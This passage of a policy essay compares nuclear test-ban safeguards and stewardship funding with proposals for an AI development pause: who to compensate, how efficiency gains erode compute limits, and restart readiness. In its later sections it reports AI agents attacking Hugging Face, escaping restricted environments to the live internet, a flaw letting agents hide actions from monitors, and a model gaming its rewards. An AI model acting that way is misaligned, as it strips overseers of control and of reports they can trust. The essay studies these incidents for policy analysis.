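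The defense secretary, William Cohen, accepted that some cheating would go unseen, but argued that the United States could detect any testing extensive enough to undermine its deterrent and did not need to detect more. Robinson thought tests below a kiloton could be useful for some designs and that nobody would ever detect them reliably. He worried that the United States might observe a limit of zero while other countries ran tests too small to detect, and preferred a rule that let every country do whatever monitors could not detect. The safeguards included a commitment to more research on monitoring, but they could not change the treaty's limit of zero.

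Warner's standard of proof made these doubts harder to overcome. Because the treaty would affect vital security interests for decades, he wanted the case for it to be "beyond any reasonable doubt". No director could honestly meet that standard, since success was uncertain, as Browne, Tarter and Robinson had each said. For Warner, that uncertainty alone was enough to justify voting against the treaty.

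Voting against the treaty was also easy because rejecting it would not restart testing. Warner said he would not advise Clinton or his successor to test. According to International Information Programs, a US government news service, other opponents also supported continuing the moratorium. A senator could therefore reject the treaty and still keep the halt in testing, the laboratories' research programme and the freedom to test later. In 1963, by contrast, a vote against the Limited Test Ban Treaty would have meant accepting more explosions in the atmosphere.

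Clinton blamed the defeat on "reckless partisanship" (quoted in the Acronym Institute's *Senate rejection of Test Ban*). The vote partly supports him. Every Democrat except Byrd voted for the treaty and all but four Republicans voted against it. Technical judgement alone would be unlikely to produce that split. But Helms could name six former defense secretaries, four former directors of central intelligence and two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs who wanted the treaty defeated. Some Republicans also preferred delay. Chuck Hagel of Nebraska wanted to wait until 2001, when a new administration could consider the treaty together with missile defence and other arms agreements.

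More time might have won over a few such senators and would have allowed Robinson's proposals to become conditions. But supporters probably could not have gained nineteen more votes, because many opponents objected to any permanent ban.

The defeat did the laboratories little harm. *Richardson Statement on Nuclear Stockpile Stewardship Program* (International Information Programs, 1999) reports that the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, announced an internal review of stewardship the day after the vote. The programme continued, and its budget kept growing. James Schlesinger, a former energy secretary, had warned in 1997 that support might erode once the treaty was ratified and the usual budget pressures returned. If he was right, the laboratories may even have been better off without the treaty, since Congress had more reason to keep them content while ratification was undecided.

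### What the last senator could charge

President Barack Obama promised in April 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively". In June, the treaty would still have been seven or eight votes short even if every Democrat voted yes, and three of the four Republicans who had supported it in 1999 had left the Senate. That month, the Congressional Research Service examined how a new set of safeguards might win the missing votes.

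The analysis describes three packages of safeguards:

- Package A contains measures that most senators would accept anyway, such as continuing stewardship and training young scientists.
- Package B adds measures that many of the treaty's supporters dislike but would accept to gain votes.
- Package C is so demanding that supporters would decide the treaty was no longer worth having.

The 67th senator has great power because 66 votes are not enough to pass the treaty. Package B is therefore whatever that senator demands, and the treaty passes only if the demand stays short of package C. A package that supporters were comfortable with would probably not win any new votes.

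Some of the measures the analysis lists show how quickly the concessions could grow. One adviser suggested that the laboratories hold a competition every five years to design simpler warheads, and the factories might build a few of the designs for practice without deploying them. Another wanted crews in Nevada to rehearse a nuclear test every year by lowering a mock device down a shaft and sealing it in. These measures would preserve skills far better than a general promise, but many foreign governments, and Americans who wanted a ban as a step towards disarmament, would see them as preparations to break the ban.

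Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, had already hinted at a larger demand. In April 2009 he said that only actual tests or investment in a new generation of warheads could ensure the safety of the stockpile. The treaty ruled out tests, and many of its supporters wanted a ban in order to prevent new warheads.

In the model, the last senator needed wants something the government can supply. This reasonably described some undecided senators, who thought the country was unlikely to test again and might use the treaty to get money for other defence programmes. But Helms asked for nothing because he wanted to defeat the treaty. The treaty needed 19 more senators in 1999, and several of the leading opponents were like him.

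According to the Congressional Research Service, the two sides also could not agree on whether the government had kept its earlier promises, because the safeguards had never defined success and each side could choose its own evidence. Supporters pointed to the money and machines stewardship had received. Opponents pointed to a loss of experienced designers and to ageing factories, including a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that still depended on steam equipment from 1954.

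More precise promises would also have problems. A fixed budget would be easy to check, but costs and needs change, and a large budget can still fund poor work. The analysis discusses annual testimony by the directors, including dissenting views, and a permanent office to monitor the safeguards. Robinson asked for much the same in 1999. Either would give the laboratories a regular chance to complain, as the Joint Chiefs' report cards did in the 1970s, but neither would oblige Congress to provide money.

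### The money promised for New START

Obama never got the test ban treaty back to a vote, but he made a bargain of this kind over New START, a treaty with Russia signed in April 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and did not restrict testing. Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, pressed for more spending on the laboratories and warhead factories. The administration first planned to spend about $80 billion over ten years, then raised that to about $85 billion in November 2010.

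On 1 December the three laboratory directors wrote to the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee that they were very pleased with the larger plan and that it would give them adequate support to maintain the warheads under the treaty's limits. The year before, the Congressional Research Service had quoted two of them, Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos and George Miller of Livermore, warning that tight budgets were putting stewardship at risk or eroding its computing work. The money evidently mattered to them, but New START did not stop any of their experiments, so they could welcome the plan without giving up anything they valued.

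The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26 on 22 December, with 13 Republicans in favour. Kyl, who had done most to increase the promised funding, voted against it. The promise gave other Republicans a reason to vote yes, including Lamar Alexander and Bob Corker of Tennessee, whose state had one of the factories that would benefit. Similarly, in 1963 the safeguards did more to persuade hesitant senators than determined critics.

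The pledge ran into trouble within a year. The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped federal spending, and for fiscal year 2012 Congress provided about $7.2 billion for weapons work instead of the planned $7.6 billion. In early 2012 the administration postponed a large plutonium building at Los Alamos, a main project in the plan, for at least five years. The Senate had foreseen a shortfall, and its terms for ratification required the president to report to Congress if appropriations fell below the plan and to explain how he would make up the difference. This requirement made the shortfall public but could not make Congress fund it.

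Spending later recovered, reaching about $12.5 billion in fiscal year 2020. The total over the full ten years was somewhat above $85 billion, before adjusting for inflation. Much of the recovery came under President Donald Trump, who wanted to modernise the arsenal for his own reasons. The government therefore spent the promised total, but not on the promised schedule, which matters to a laboratory that has to keep a construction project going or a team together.

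### Where testing stands in late 2026

The financial guarantee to the laboratories has outlasted the treaties that produced it. New START expired in February 2026, and the United States has still not ratified the test ban. Yet the president requested $19.9 billion for weapons work in fiscal year 2025, almost four times the yearly average from 1996 to 2008, before adjusting for inflation. The comparison overstates what the laboratories gained, because the account also covers factories and new warheads, but it does show that the money no longer depends on a bargain over testing. Presidents of both parties now want the weapons replaced, and the laboratories and factories do that work.

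Readiness to test has fared worse, as it did after 1963. The official goal is still to resume underground tests 24 to 36 months after an order, compared with two months for some atmospheric tests in 1965. Clinton's safeguard set no deadline, so this long delay does not violate it.

Trump's call for nuclear tests in October 2025 has not so far led to a nuclear explosion, and the moratorium still stands. Before his announcement, the annual stockpile reviews had continued to find no need for a nuclear test, and in April 2025 Brandon Williams, his nominee to run the National Nuclear Security Administration, had told senators that he would not advise one. Stewardship has maintained the country's warheads without nuclear tests, as the laboratory directors hoped in 1999 but could not promise, at least for the warheads it already has.

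That success gives a president no technical reason to test, but Trump gave a political one, which was to match other countries. He could end the moratorium without asking the directors or the Senate, though he would need money from Congress for a serious testing programme. The safeguards of the 1990s were designed for a president who wanted to keep a ban but feared that a warhead might fail, so they offer little protection against one who trusts the warheads and wants to test anyway.

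## Who would have to be compensated in an AI pause, and with what?

An AI pause would impose different losses on researchers, AI companies and their investors. Replacing researchers' pay might cost about as much as stockpile stewardship did. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and their leaders have mostly asked for rules that also bind their competitors, not for money. Investors could lose far more than the United States has ever paid its weapons laboratories.

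### One funder or many owners

The weapons laboratories were fairly simple to compensate. Their owner, the federal government, also decided whether they could test, so it could stop the tests and fund other work from the same budget. The laboratories had no shareholders to satisfy. Their scientists could find other jobs, but those who wanted to keep designing warheads had almost nowhere else to do it.

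AI companies have many owners and customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began selling shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its customers and researchers can move to rivals, some of them in China. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* explains that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. A payment to Anthropic could therefore end up with one of its competitors.

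| Recipient | Main losses in a pause | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Work on the most capable models; part of the value of their shares | Pay, safety research, access to large public computers |
| Companies | Their lead over rivals; sales of future models; a use for computing power already ordered | Sales of existing models, equal limits on rivals, public contracts for safety research |
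| Investors | Expected growth in the companies' value | Profits from existing models, which would cover only part of the loss |

### What researchers would lose

Many researchers may already accept that a slowdown could be necessary. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Washington research group Institute for Progress, gives a count of more than 1,300 signatures.

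The weapons laboratory directors of 1978, by contrast, went to the White House to argue against a test ban. But the AI employees asked for the ability to slow down later and did not agree to stop work, as thezvi stresses while endorsing their letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Someone could sign it and still resent a halt to their own project. The signers are a minority of the companies' staff, since Anthropic alone employed about 5,300 people in September.

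A researcher might keep their salary if their employer stayed in business and offered them other work. Anthropic has already tried this on a small scale, at its own expense. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following them.

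Six weeks is short, however, and the staff expect the training to go ahead. A halt of several years would be harder on people who joined to build new models. Carter's energy secretary had the same worry about weapons designers in 1978.

Safety research would be a better substitute if it came with enough computing power to study advanced models. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports that universities could not offer this in 2024, when companies had more than 1,000 times as much computing power, and recommends that governments keep investing in public AI research. A public computing centre could give researchers whose work was halted somewhere else to work, but it would have to be far larger than a normal university facility to attract them.

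### What it would cost to pay them

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to replace researchers' pay. Suppose a pause affected 5,300 people across the industry, a number equal to Anthropic's whole staff. Much of their pay comes in shares, so the estimate depends on how those shares are counted:

- **Lower figure:** NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* gives a share-based pay expense of $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026. At that rate, a year would cost $4.4 billion, or about $830,000 per person. This leaves out restricted stock units, which staff receive as shares after meeting conditions such as years of service.
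- **Higher figure:** Anthropic expects to record $23.7 billion for those units over an average of about 2.1 years, and $3.1 billion for other awards over about 1.3 years. Spread evenly, that comes to nearly $14 billion a year, or $2.6 million per person.

Cash salaries of $400,000 each, a figure assumed only for this calculation, would add about $2 billion, bringing the total to roughly $6.5 billion to $16 billion a year. Paying only the letter's 1,300 signers at the same rates would cost about $1.6 billion to $3.9 billion.

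The stewardship-era average of $5.3 billion a year would be nearly $10 billion at 2026 prices, about the same as the estimate for researchers' pay, but the stewardship money also covered lasers, computers and work on warheads. The higher pay figure probably overstates what a government would need to pay, because researchers would keep their existing shares and many would keep their jobs. But Anthropic's figures are averages for all its staff, and its leading researchers may earn much more.

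### A precedent for paying individuals

After the Soviet Union broke up, other governments worried that its weapons scientists, many of them suddenly poor, would sell their skills abroad. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It funded civilian research projects and paid the scientists directly for their work on them.

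The grants compensated scientists without having to satisfy their institutes. A scientist could accept a grant and keep a job at a weapons institute, so the money paid for time on civilian research without requiring a promise to give up weapons work. The grants' effect is hard to measure because nobody can know how many scientists would have gone abroad without them.

The centre could also do a lot with modest grants because Russian salaries had collapsed. A grant of that size would matter little to an AI researcher with shares worth millions, and other companies would compete to hire them. Yet a national AI pause would create a similar risk, since researchers could take their knowledge to a country that had not paused. Grants would be most useful for the few specialists likely to leave, especially if they provided interesting work and barred recipients from joining a developer outside the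 pause. If grants went to every researcher, most of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway.

### What companies would lose

Anthropic could earn a large income without training a new model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion running its models for customers. After also paying partners and marketing costs, it kept an estimated 66 cents of every dollar. It spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude.

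If Anthropic could have avoided that $5.9 billion, its half-year operating loss of $693 million would have become a profit of more than $5 billion. It also had more customer demand than it could meet, so it could have sold some of the computing power that a pause freed up. Even without compensation, a pause might make the company more profitable at first.

But Anthropic has ordered computing power for a much larger business. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Once suppliers delivered everything, the five largest computing deals with stated amounts would cost an average of about $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its spring pace. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* says Anthropic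 must pay for much of this capacity even if it doesn't use it. The biggest payments would go to Google and Amazon.

A government could rent the spare capacity for safety research, which would help the company and give researchers something to work on. At the early 2026 rate, taking over Anthropic's research and internal computing would cost about $12 billion a year. That is more than the inflation-adjusted budget for stewardship, and it would cover only one company. Covering the future contracts would cost several times as much.

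Anthropic has its own money to cover the costs of a delay. In June, before the share sale, it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. This is a good reason not to subsidise a short pause, but the new contracts cost $103 billion a year and could quickly use up that money if customers did not want the capacity.

*Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that when a company slows down alone, every week of delay lets a rival release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate even though both would gain from cooperation. A pause that applied equally to every American company would prevent most of the loss to rivals without any payment.

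American companies would still face Chinese rivals during a domestic pause. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. American companies would lose income, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. These rough forecasts suggest that a domestic pause could protect the companies for months, but a pause of several years would need China's agreement.

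### The losses no government would cover

Investors paid for growth that a pause might prevent. Before its share sale, Anthropic was reported to be worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, which makes sense only if investors expect its profits to rise far above what it earns today. If a long pause cut the lower figure by a tenth, investors would lose $150 billion. That is more than twice what Congress spent on the weapons programme over 13 years, before adjusting for inflation.

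The industry's spending plans are even larger. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the four firms planned to spend that much on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment. In its first 13 years, stewardship cost little more than 1 per cent of that a year, even at today's prices. The firms would still own the equipment during a pause and could use much of it to serve customers, so the $725 billion does not measure what a pause would destroy. But with planned spending this large, a government could not buy the industry's consent by funding it as it funded the laboratories.

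Investors also have a weaker claim than staff or suppliers. They bought shares knowing that regulation might cost them money, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance their financial interests against the public's. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that the prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress and reduce its revenue. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it announced the November delay. The rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a real pause, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and the delay was short.

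### What the companies have asked for

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have mainly asked for common rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" after his company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic offered in its October prospectus to admit independent evaluators unilaterally, but in thezvi's reading it would accept other limits only if they covered the whole industry.

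A month later Anthropic said that, besides the six-week delay, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to require everyone to wait about 60 to 90 days when a new model is much more powerful. He also wants legal limits on AI systems improving themselves and a ban on training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards.

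Amodei also declined two things a company might have demanded in return. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that federal rules should leave states free to go further, and that obeying those rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's lobbying has been less clear. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the bill's language on overriding state laws.

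OpenAI responded the day Amodei's essay was published. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI could exceed human abilities and raising that limit as safety methods improved. They wanted the whole industry to agree on safety rules so that careful companies would not lose out, but did not explain what government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

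Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, might prevent AI companies from coordinating a pause. An exemption would cost the Treasury nothing and could be worth more to the companies than a subsidy.

These terms are for slowing down, but Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". An international agreement could address one of his reasons, that authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. Compensation would not answer two others, that a pause would delay large benefits and that companies can build AI safely. Similarly, no package of safeguards could have satisfied the senators who opposed any permanent test ban in 1999.

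The companies have also offered to give up little so far. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when it originally planned to start training, and that it released new products on schedule in the weeks before the announcement. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply to the charge that six weeks is trivial. He considers it "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a reasonable argument about competition, but it shows how little time a company is willing to give up alone.

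### What pause proposals offer

Few published proposals for a pause offer money to the researchers or companies they would halt. Most let the companies keep earning instead.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the most detailed version. It suggests the government could begin with a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. Later, companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of it for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. They would either publish the safety research or donate that share of computing power to outside non-profit groups. Publication would discourage companies from using the safety share for their own advantage, because competitors would get the results too.

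Anthropic used at most 27 per cent of its computing for customers in early 2026, so the 70 per cent rule would require it to more than double that share. This might raise its income, because customers are waiting. The plan does not include payments to staff or companies, although it mentions subsidies as one possible way to encourage slower development.

Fist and colleagues come closer to proposing compensation. If automated research crossed a danger threshold, they would have the government "incentivize" companies to move staff and computing power to new applications or safety work. That word could cover tax breaks or grants as well as penalties, and it leaves open who would pay. They also want to avoid policies that disadvantage cautious companies.

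In October 2026, academic researchers proposed a pause of about ten years. Their plan, which two of them describe in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, would stop production of chips that can train new frontier models and replace them with chips that can only run existing models. Customers would keep their services, and chip makers would still have chips to sell. Researchers who train new models would lose their main work for a decade, which is longer than the halts that worried the weapons laboratories in 1978.

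Two older proposals rely on treating competitors equally. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops certain research, and its competitors stop related work too. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a worldwide pause because it doesn't expect companies or countries to risk their competitive advantage by pausing alone.

### The case for paying and the objections

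Compensation would be most useful if a pause depended on people who could obstruct it, as the Joint Chiefs could have obstructed the 1963 treaty. AI companies could lobby Congress or move work abroad, and their engineers know best how to hide a forbidden training run. Paying them to do peaceful work instead might make them more willing to cooperate with inspectors. Fairness is also an argument for compensating companies that signed lawful contracts before anyone announced a pause.

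Payments based on lost business would reward the companies that had taken the largest risks. A developer that expected the government to pay for its unused computing power would have a reason to order more. Congress could reduce this problem by excluding contracts signed after a fixed date, or by paying only for new safety work. Paying for safety work would also give the public something for its money, as stockpile stewardship did.

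The leading AI companies would have little claim to cash compensation if a pause protected them from competition. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' argument that slowing the largest developers could strengthen their position just as others were trying to catch up. Whether this happened would depend on the rules. A limit that applied only above a high capability level would let smaller companies close the gap, while a ban on all large training runs would keep them behind.

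Public payments to highly paid researchers would also be hard to defend while other workers lost jobs to AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed wage insurance and a larger safety net for people affected by AI disruption. Voters might reasonably want public money to go to displaced office workers before it goes to the people who built the systems.

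The government could also simply require a pause. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of a model, according to Fortune (2026). AI Futures Project believes the government could already order American companies to slow down with almost no preparation, though some of its proposals might need an act of Congress. The 1992 halt to nuclear testing is a precedent for imposing a pause before providing compensation.

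Compensating companies would be less necessary than compensating specialists, because a law can stop a training run in the United States but cannot easily make a researcher stay in the country or work with enthusiasm on safety. Funding research jobs and computing would address that problem and cost about as much as stewardship. Paying shareholders would cost much more and would not keep researchers at work.

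## Would permitted research and readiness to restart defeat an AI pause?

An AI pause that stopped only the largest training runs could lose much of its effect within a few years, because researchers would keep learning to get more out of smaller runs. Countries could easily stay ready to restart, since the chips would stay in ordinary use and most of the staff would keep working. They might be too ready, because a country that could restart within days would give others little warning.

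### What researchers could keep doing

After 1963, the United States kept improving its weapons through underground testing under Safeguard A, but the Limited Test Ban Treaty still ended most of the fallout from American and Soviet tests. An AI pause would have no such separate benefit. Its supporters mainly want to stop AI systems from becoming more capable before developers know how to control them, so permitted work that made the systems more capable would undermine the pause.

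Safety research is the easiest work to defend, but it can also help developers build stronger models. Much of modern training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped making changes to these tasks for about a month while it overhauled them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Staff found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks, including some that were broken and some that a model could pass by cheating, and fixed them so that models would not learn to cheat. The repairs probably also made later training more productive, since a model learns little useful from a broken task.

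Work on small models can prepare the way for large ones. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company meanwhile used smaller training runs to study how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This was a sensible precaution, but the small runs were meant to make the large one possible.

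AI could keep advancing even under a ban on all training. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) points out that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run if it has more computing power to reason through each problem. Companies could also keep using existing models to do research.

### A fixed limit and better methods

Research into efficiency would be the hardest kind to reconcile with a pause. Governments could limit the computing power used in a single training run fairly easily, because a large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which monitors can look for. But Daley warns that more efficient methods might let a developer stay within the limit and still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

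Suppose methods become three times more efficient each year, so that a developer needs only a third as much computing power to get the same result. After two years, a run at the limit would achieve as much as a run with nine times as much computing power would have achieved at the start. If methods became six times more efficient each year, the multiple would be 36.

| Time since the pause began | Value of a run at the limit, if efficiency triples each year | Value if efficiency rises sixfold each year |
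|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.7 times the limit | 2.4 times |
| One year | 3 times | 6 times |
| Two years | 9 times | 36 times |
| Three years | 27 times | 216 times |

A strict limit would only postpone the problem. If governments set it at a tenth of the largest run before the pause, developers could match that run after about 25 months at the slower rate or 15 months at the faster one.

Both rates are assumptions for illustration, and the true rate is very uncertain. A method that saves a lot of computing power on one kind of task may save little on another. Progress might also slow during a pause, because researchers could not run large experiments to test which ideas from small models still work in big ones. If efficiency rose by only 50% a year, a run at the limit would be as effective after two years as a run with just over twice the computing power at the start. Research by AI systems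 might instead speed up progress.

Governments could lower the limit as methods improved. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends updating any such threshold so that it still covers dangerous development. Regulators would have to cut the limit to about 11 or 3 per cent of its original level to offset two years of progress at the assumed rates. They would also need to know how fast methods were improving, and the companies they regulated would have the best information.

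### How much time a partial pause gains

Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing during its pretraining delay, which will last until at least January 2027, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. UA.News reports that Amodei expects these projects to make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the delay will achieve much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he believes his model slightly underestimates the effect.

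Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's schedule while Lifland was estimating when AI would become dangerous. An AI model can be delayed by weeks and still benefit from what researchers learned in the meantime. Lifland's figure comes from a forecasting model, and he favours a much broader pause, so the figure is best treated as a sign that the effect may be small.

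In Lifland's model, restrictions on using new AI systems for research have a larger effect. He estimates that if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait in place while AI takes over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027. All these figures are the middle of a wide range.

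How much time a pause needs to gain depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small", and he wants them to slow down enough to make those choices well. Lifland expects making AI safe to take many years. If Amodei is right, a pause that lets research continue may gain enough time for better security and testing, but if Lifland is right, that research could use up most of the time gained.

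### What the company pauses showed

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work several times in 2026. Because these stops were voluntary and lasted weeks, they provide little evidence about a pause of several years, but they do show how companies divide work into what must stop and what may continue.

| Pause | What stopped | For how long | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | Staff re-certified each repaired task |
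| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for a large run | Staff checked each kind of work separately |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks | Most resumed with a new automatic monitor; some waited for manual review |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Staff repaired flaws that AI agents had found in simulated attacks |
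| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Planned for January if the company is satisfied with its security |

In each case the company stopped the work it thought most dangerous and continued much of the rest. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's summer pause. OpenAI said the partial halt brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. But the halt did not stop the company from finishing a much stronger model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days after the large run restarted, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyberattack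 skills and would be released soon.

Anthropic also showed that a company can move people quickly. In a security drive that began in April, it transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic set strict conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

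These transfers probably worked partly because each team knew what it had to finish before going back. In a pause with no agreed end, the company could not tell teams what would allow them to return.

The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

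OpenAI had good reason to test its defences before restarting. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that agents in its simulated attacks had escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. Finding and repairing such flaws was a benefit of the pause. But a rival government would not accept a restart that it learned about three weeks later, on the company's own word.

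### Restarting without a test island

Safeguard C was hard to keep because much of the equipment for atmospheric tests had little other use. AI companies would have no comparable reason to let their equipment decay, because chips that train models can also run them for customers. The engineers who maintain a data centre do much the same work either way.

Permitted research would let researchers keep practicing the remaining skills. If all training stopped, pretraining specialists might lose their purpose, as some Los Alamos specialists did during the first moratorium. Letting them train smaller models would prevent this. The research permitted under Safeguard A would therefore provide much of the readiness to restart required by Safeguard C, at no extra cost.

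A developer can also resume a halted training run from a saved copy. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. The company went back to a copy saved three days earlier, changed the tasks and continued training. A developer that still had a saved copy, a working data centre and its staff might restart a run within days. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days even with the simulated attacks and repairs.

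A company would restart more slowly if it had promised its chips to customers or moved its specialists to other jobs. New security rules can also delay work. In mid-August, many of the jobs involving Astra were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to safer systems. But a company could remove most of these obstacles by cancelling a contract or changing a rule, whereas the nuclear testers of 1961 had to rebuild a task force and get access to an island.

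After a restart, monitors might notice a large training run's use of chips and power before the run finished, because it would probably take weeks or months. Preparing for it may take only days, whereas a nuclear test takes months to prepare and is over in an instant. Further reinforcement learning on an existing model could be quicker and harder to spot than a large training run.

### Deterrence and warning

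The case for readiness is that it makes cheating less worthwhile. A government that can restart quickly doesn't need to cheat as a precaution, and a rival that breaks the agreement can expect only a short lead. Readiness could also make it easier for military leaders and legislators to accept a pause, as it did with the nuclear test ban in 1963.

But the other side can restart quickly too. Each government would then worry that the other had already begun, and might restart first to avoid falling behind. Baker argues that weak monitoring makes this more likely, because it reduces the fear of being caught and increases the temptation to cheat before others do.

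A simple calculation separates the two effects, on the assumption that monitors always notice a violation 30 days after preparations begin and that the rival then starts preparing its own run at once.

| Cheating country needs | Rival needs | When the rival notices | Cheating country's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days to restart | 90 days | Training is still 60 days away | 30 days |
| 5 days | 5 days | Training has run for 25 days | 30 days |
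| 5 days | 90 days | Training has run for 25 days | 115 days |
| 90 days | 5 days | Training is still 60 days away | None; the rival can start 55 days earlier |

When both countries are equally ready, fast restarts take away the 60 days in which the cheating country's rival could have demanded an inspection or negotiated, but they do not lengthen the cheating country's head start. Unequal readiness is worse for the slower country, as the United States found in 1961.

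A longer preparation would probably produce evidence that the calculation leaves out, so slow restarts may be safer than the table suggests. The calculation also assumes that the rival can make up a head start. Daley considers the possibility that a large enough lead in AI would last, in which case the leading country would have little reason to agree to any system that gave others warning. He adds that monitors provide information but no warning if they discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. Stopping the data centre then would not remove the copies.

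### The choices that would decide the outcome

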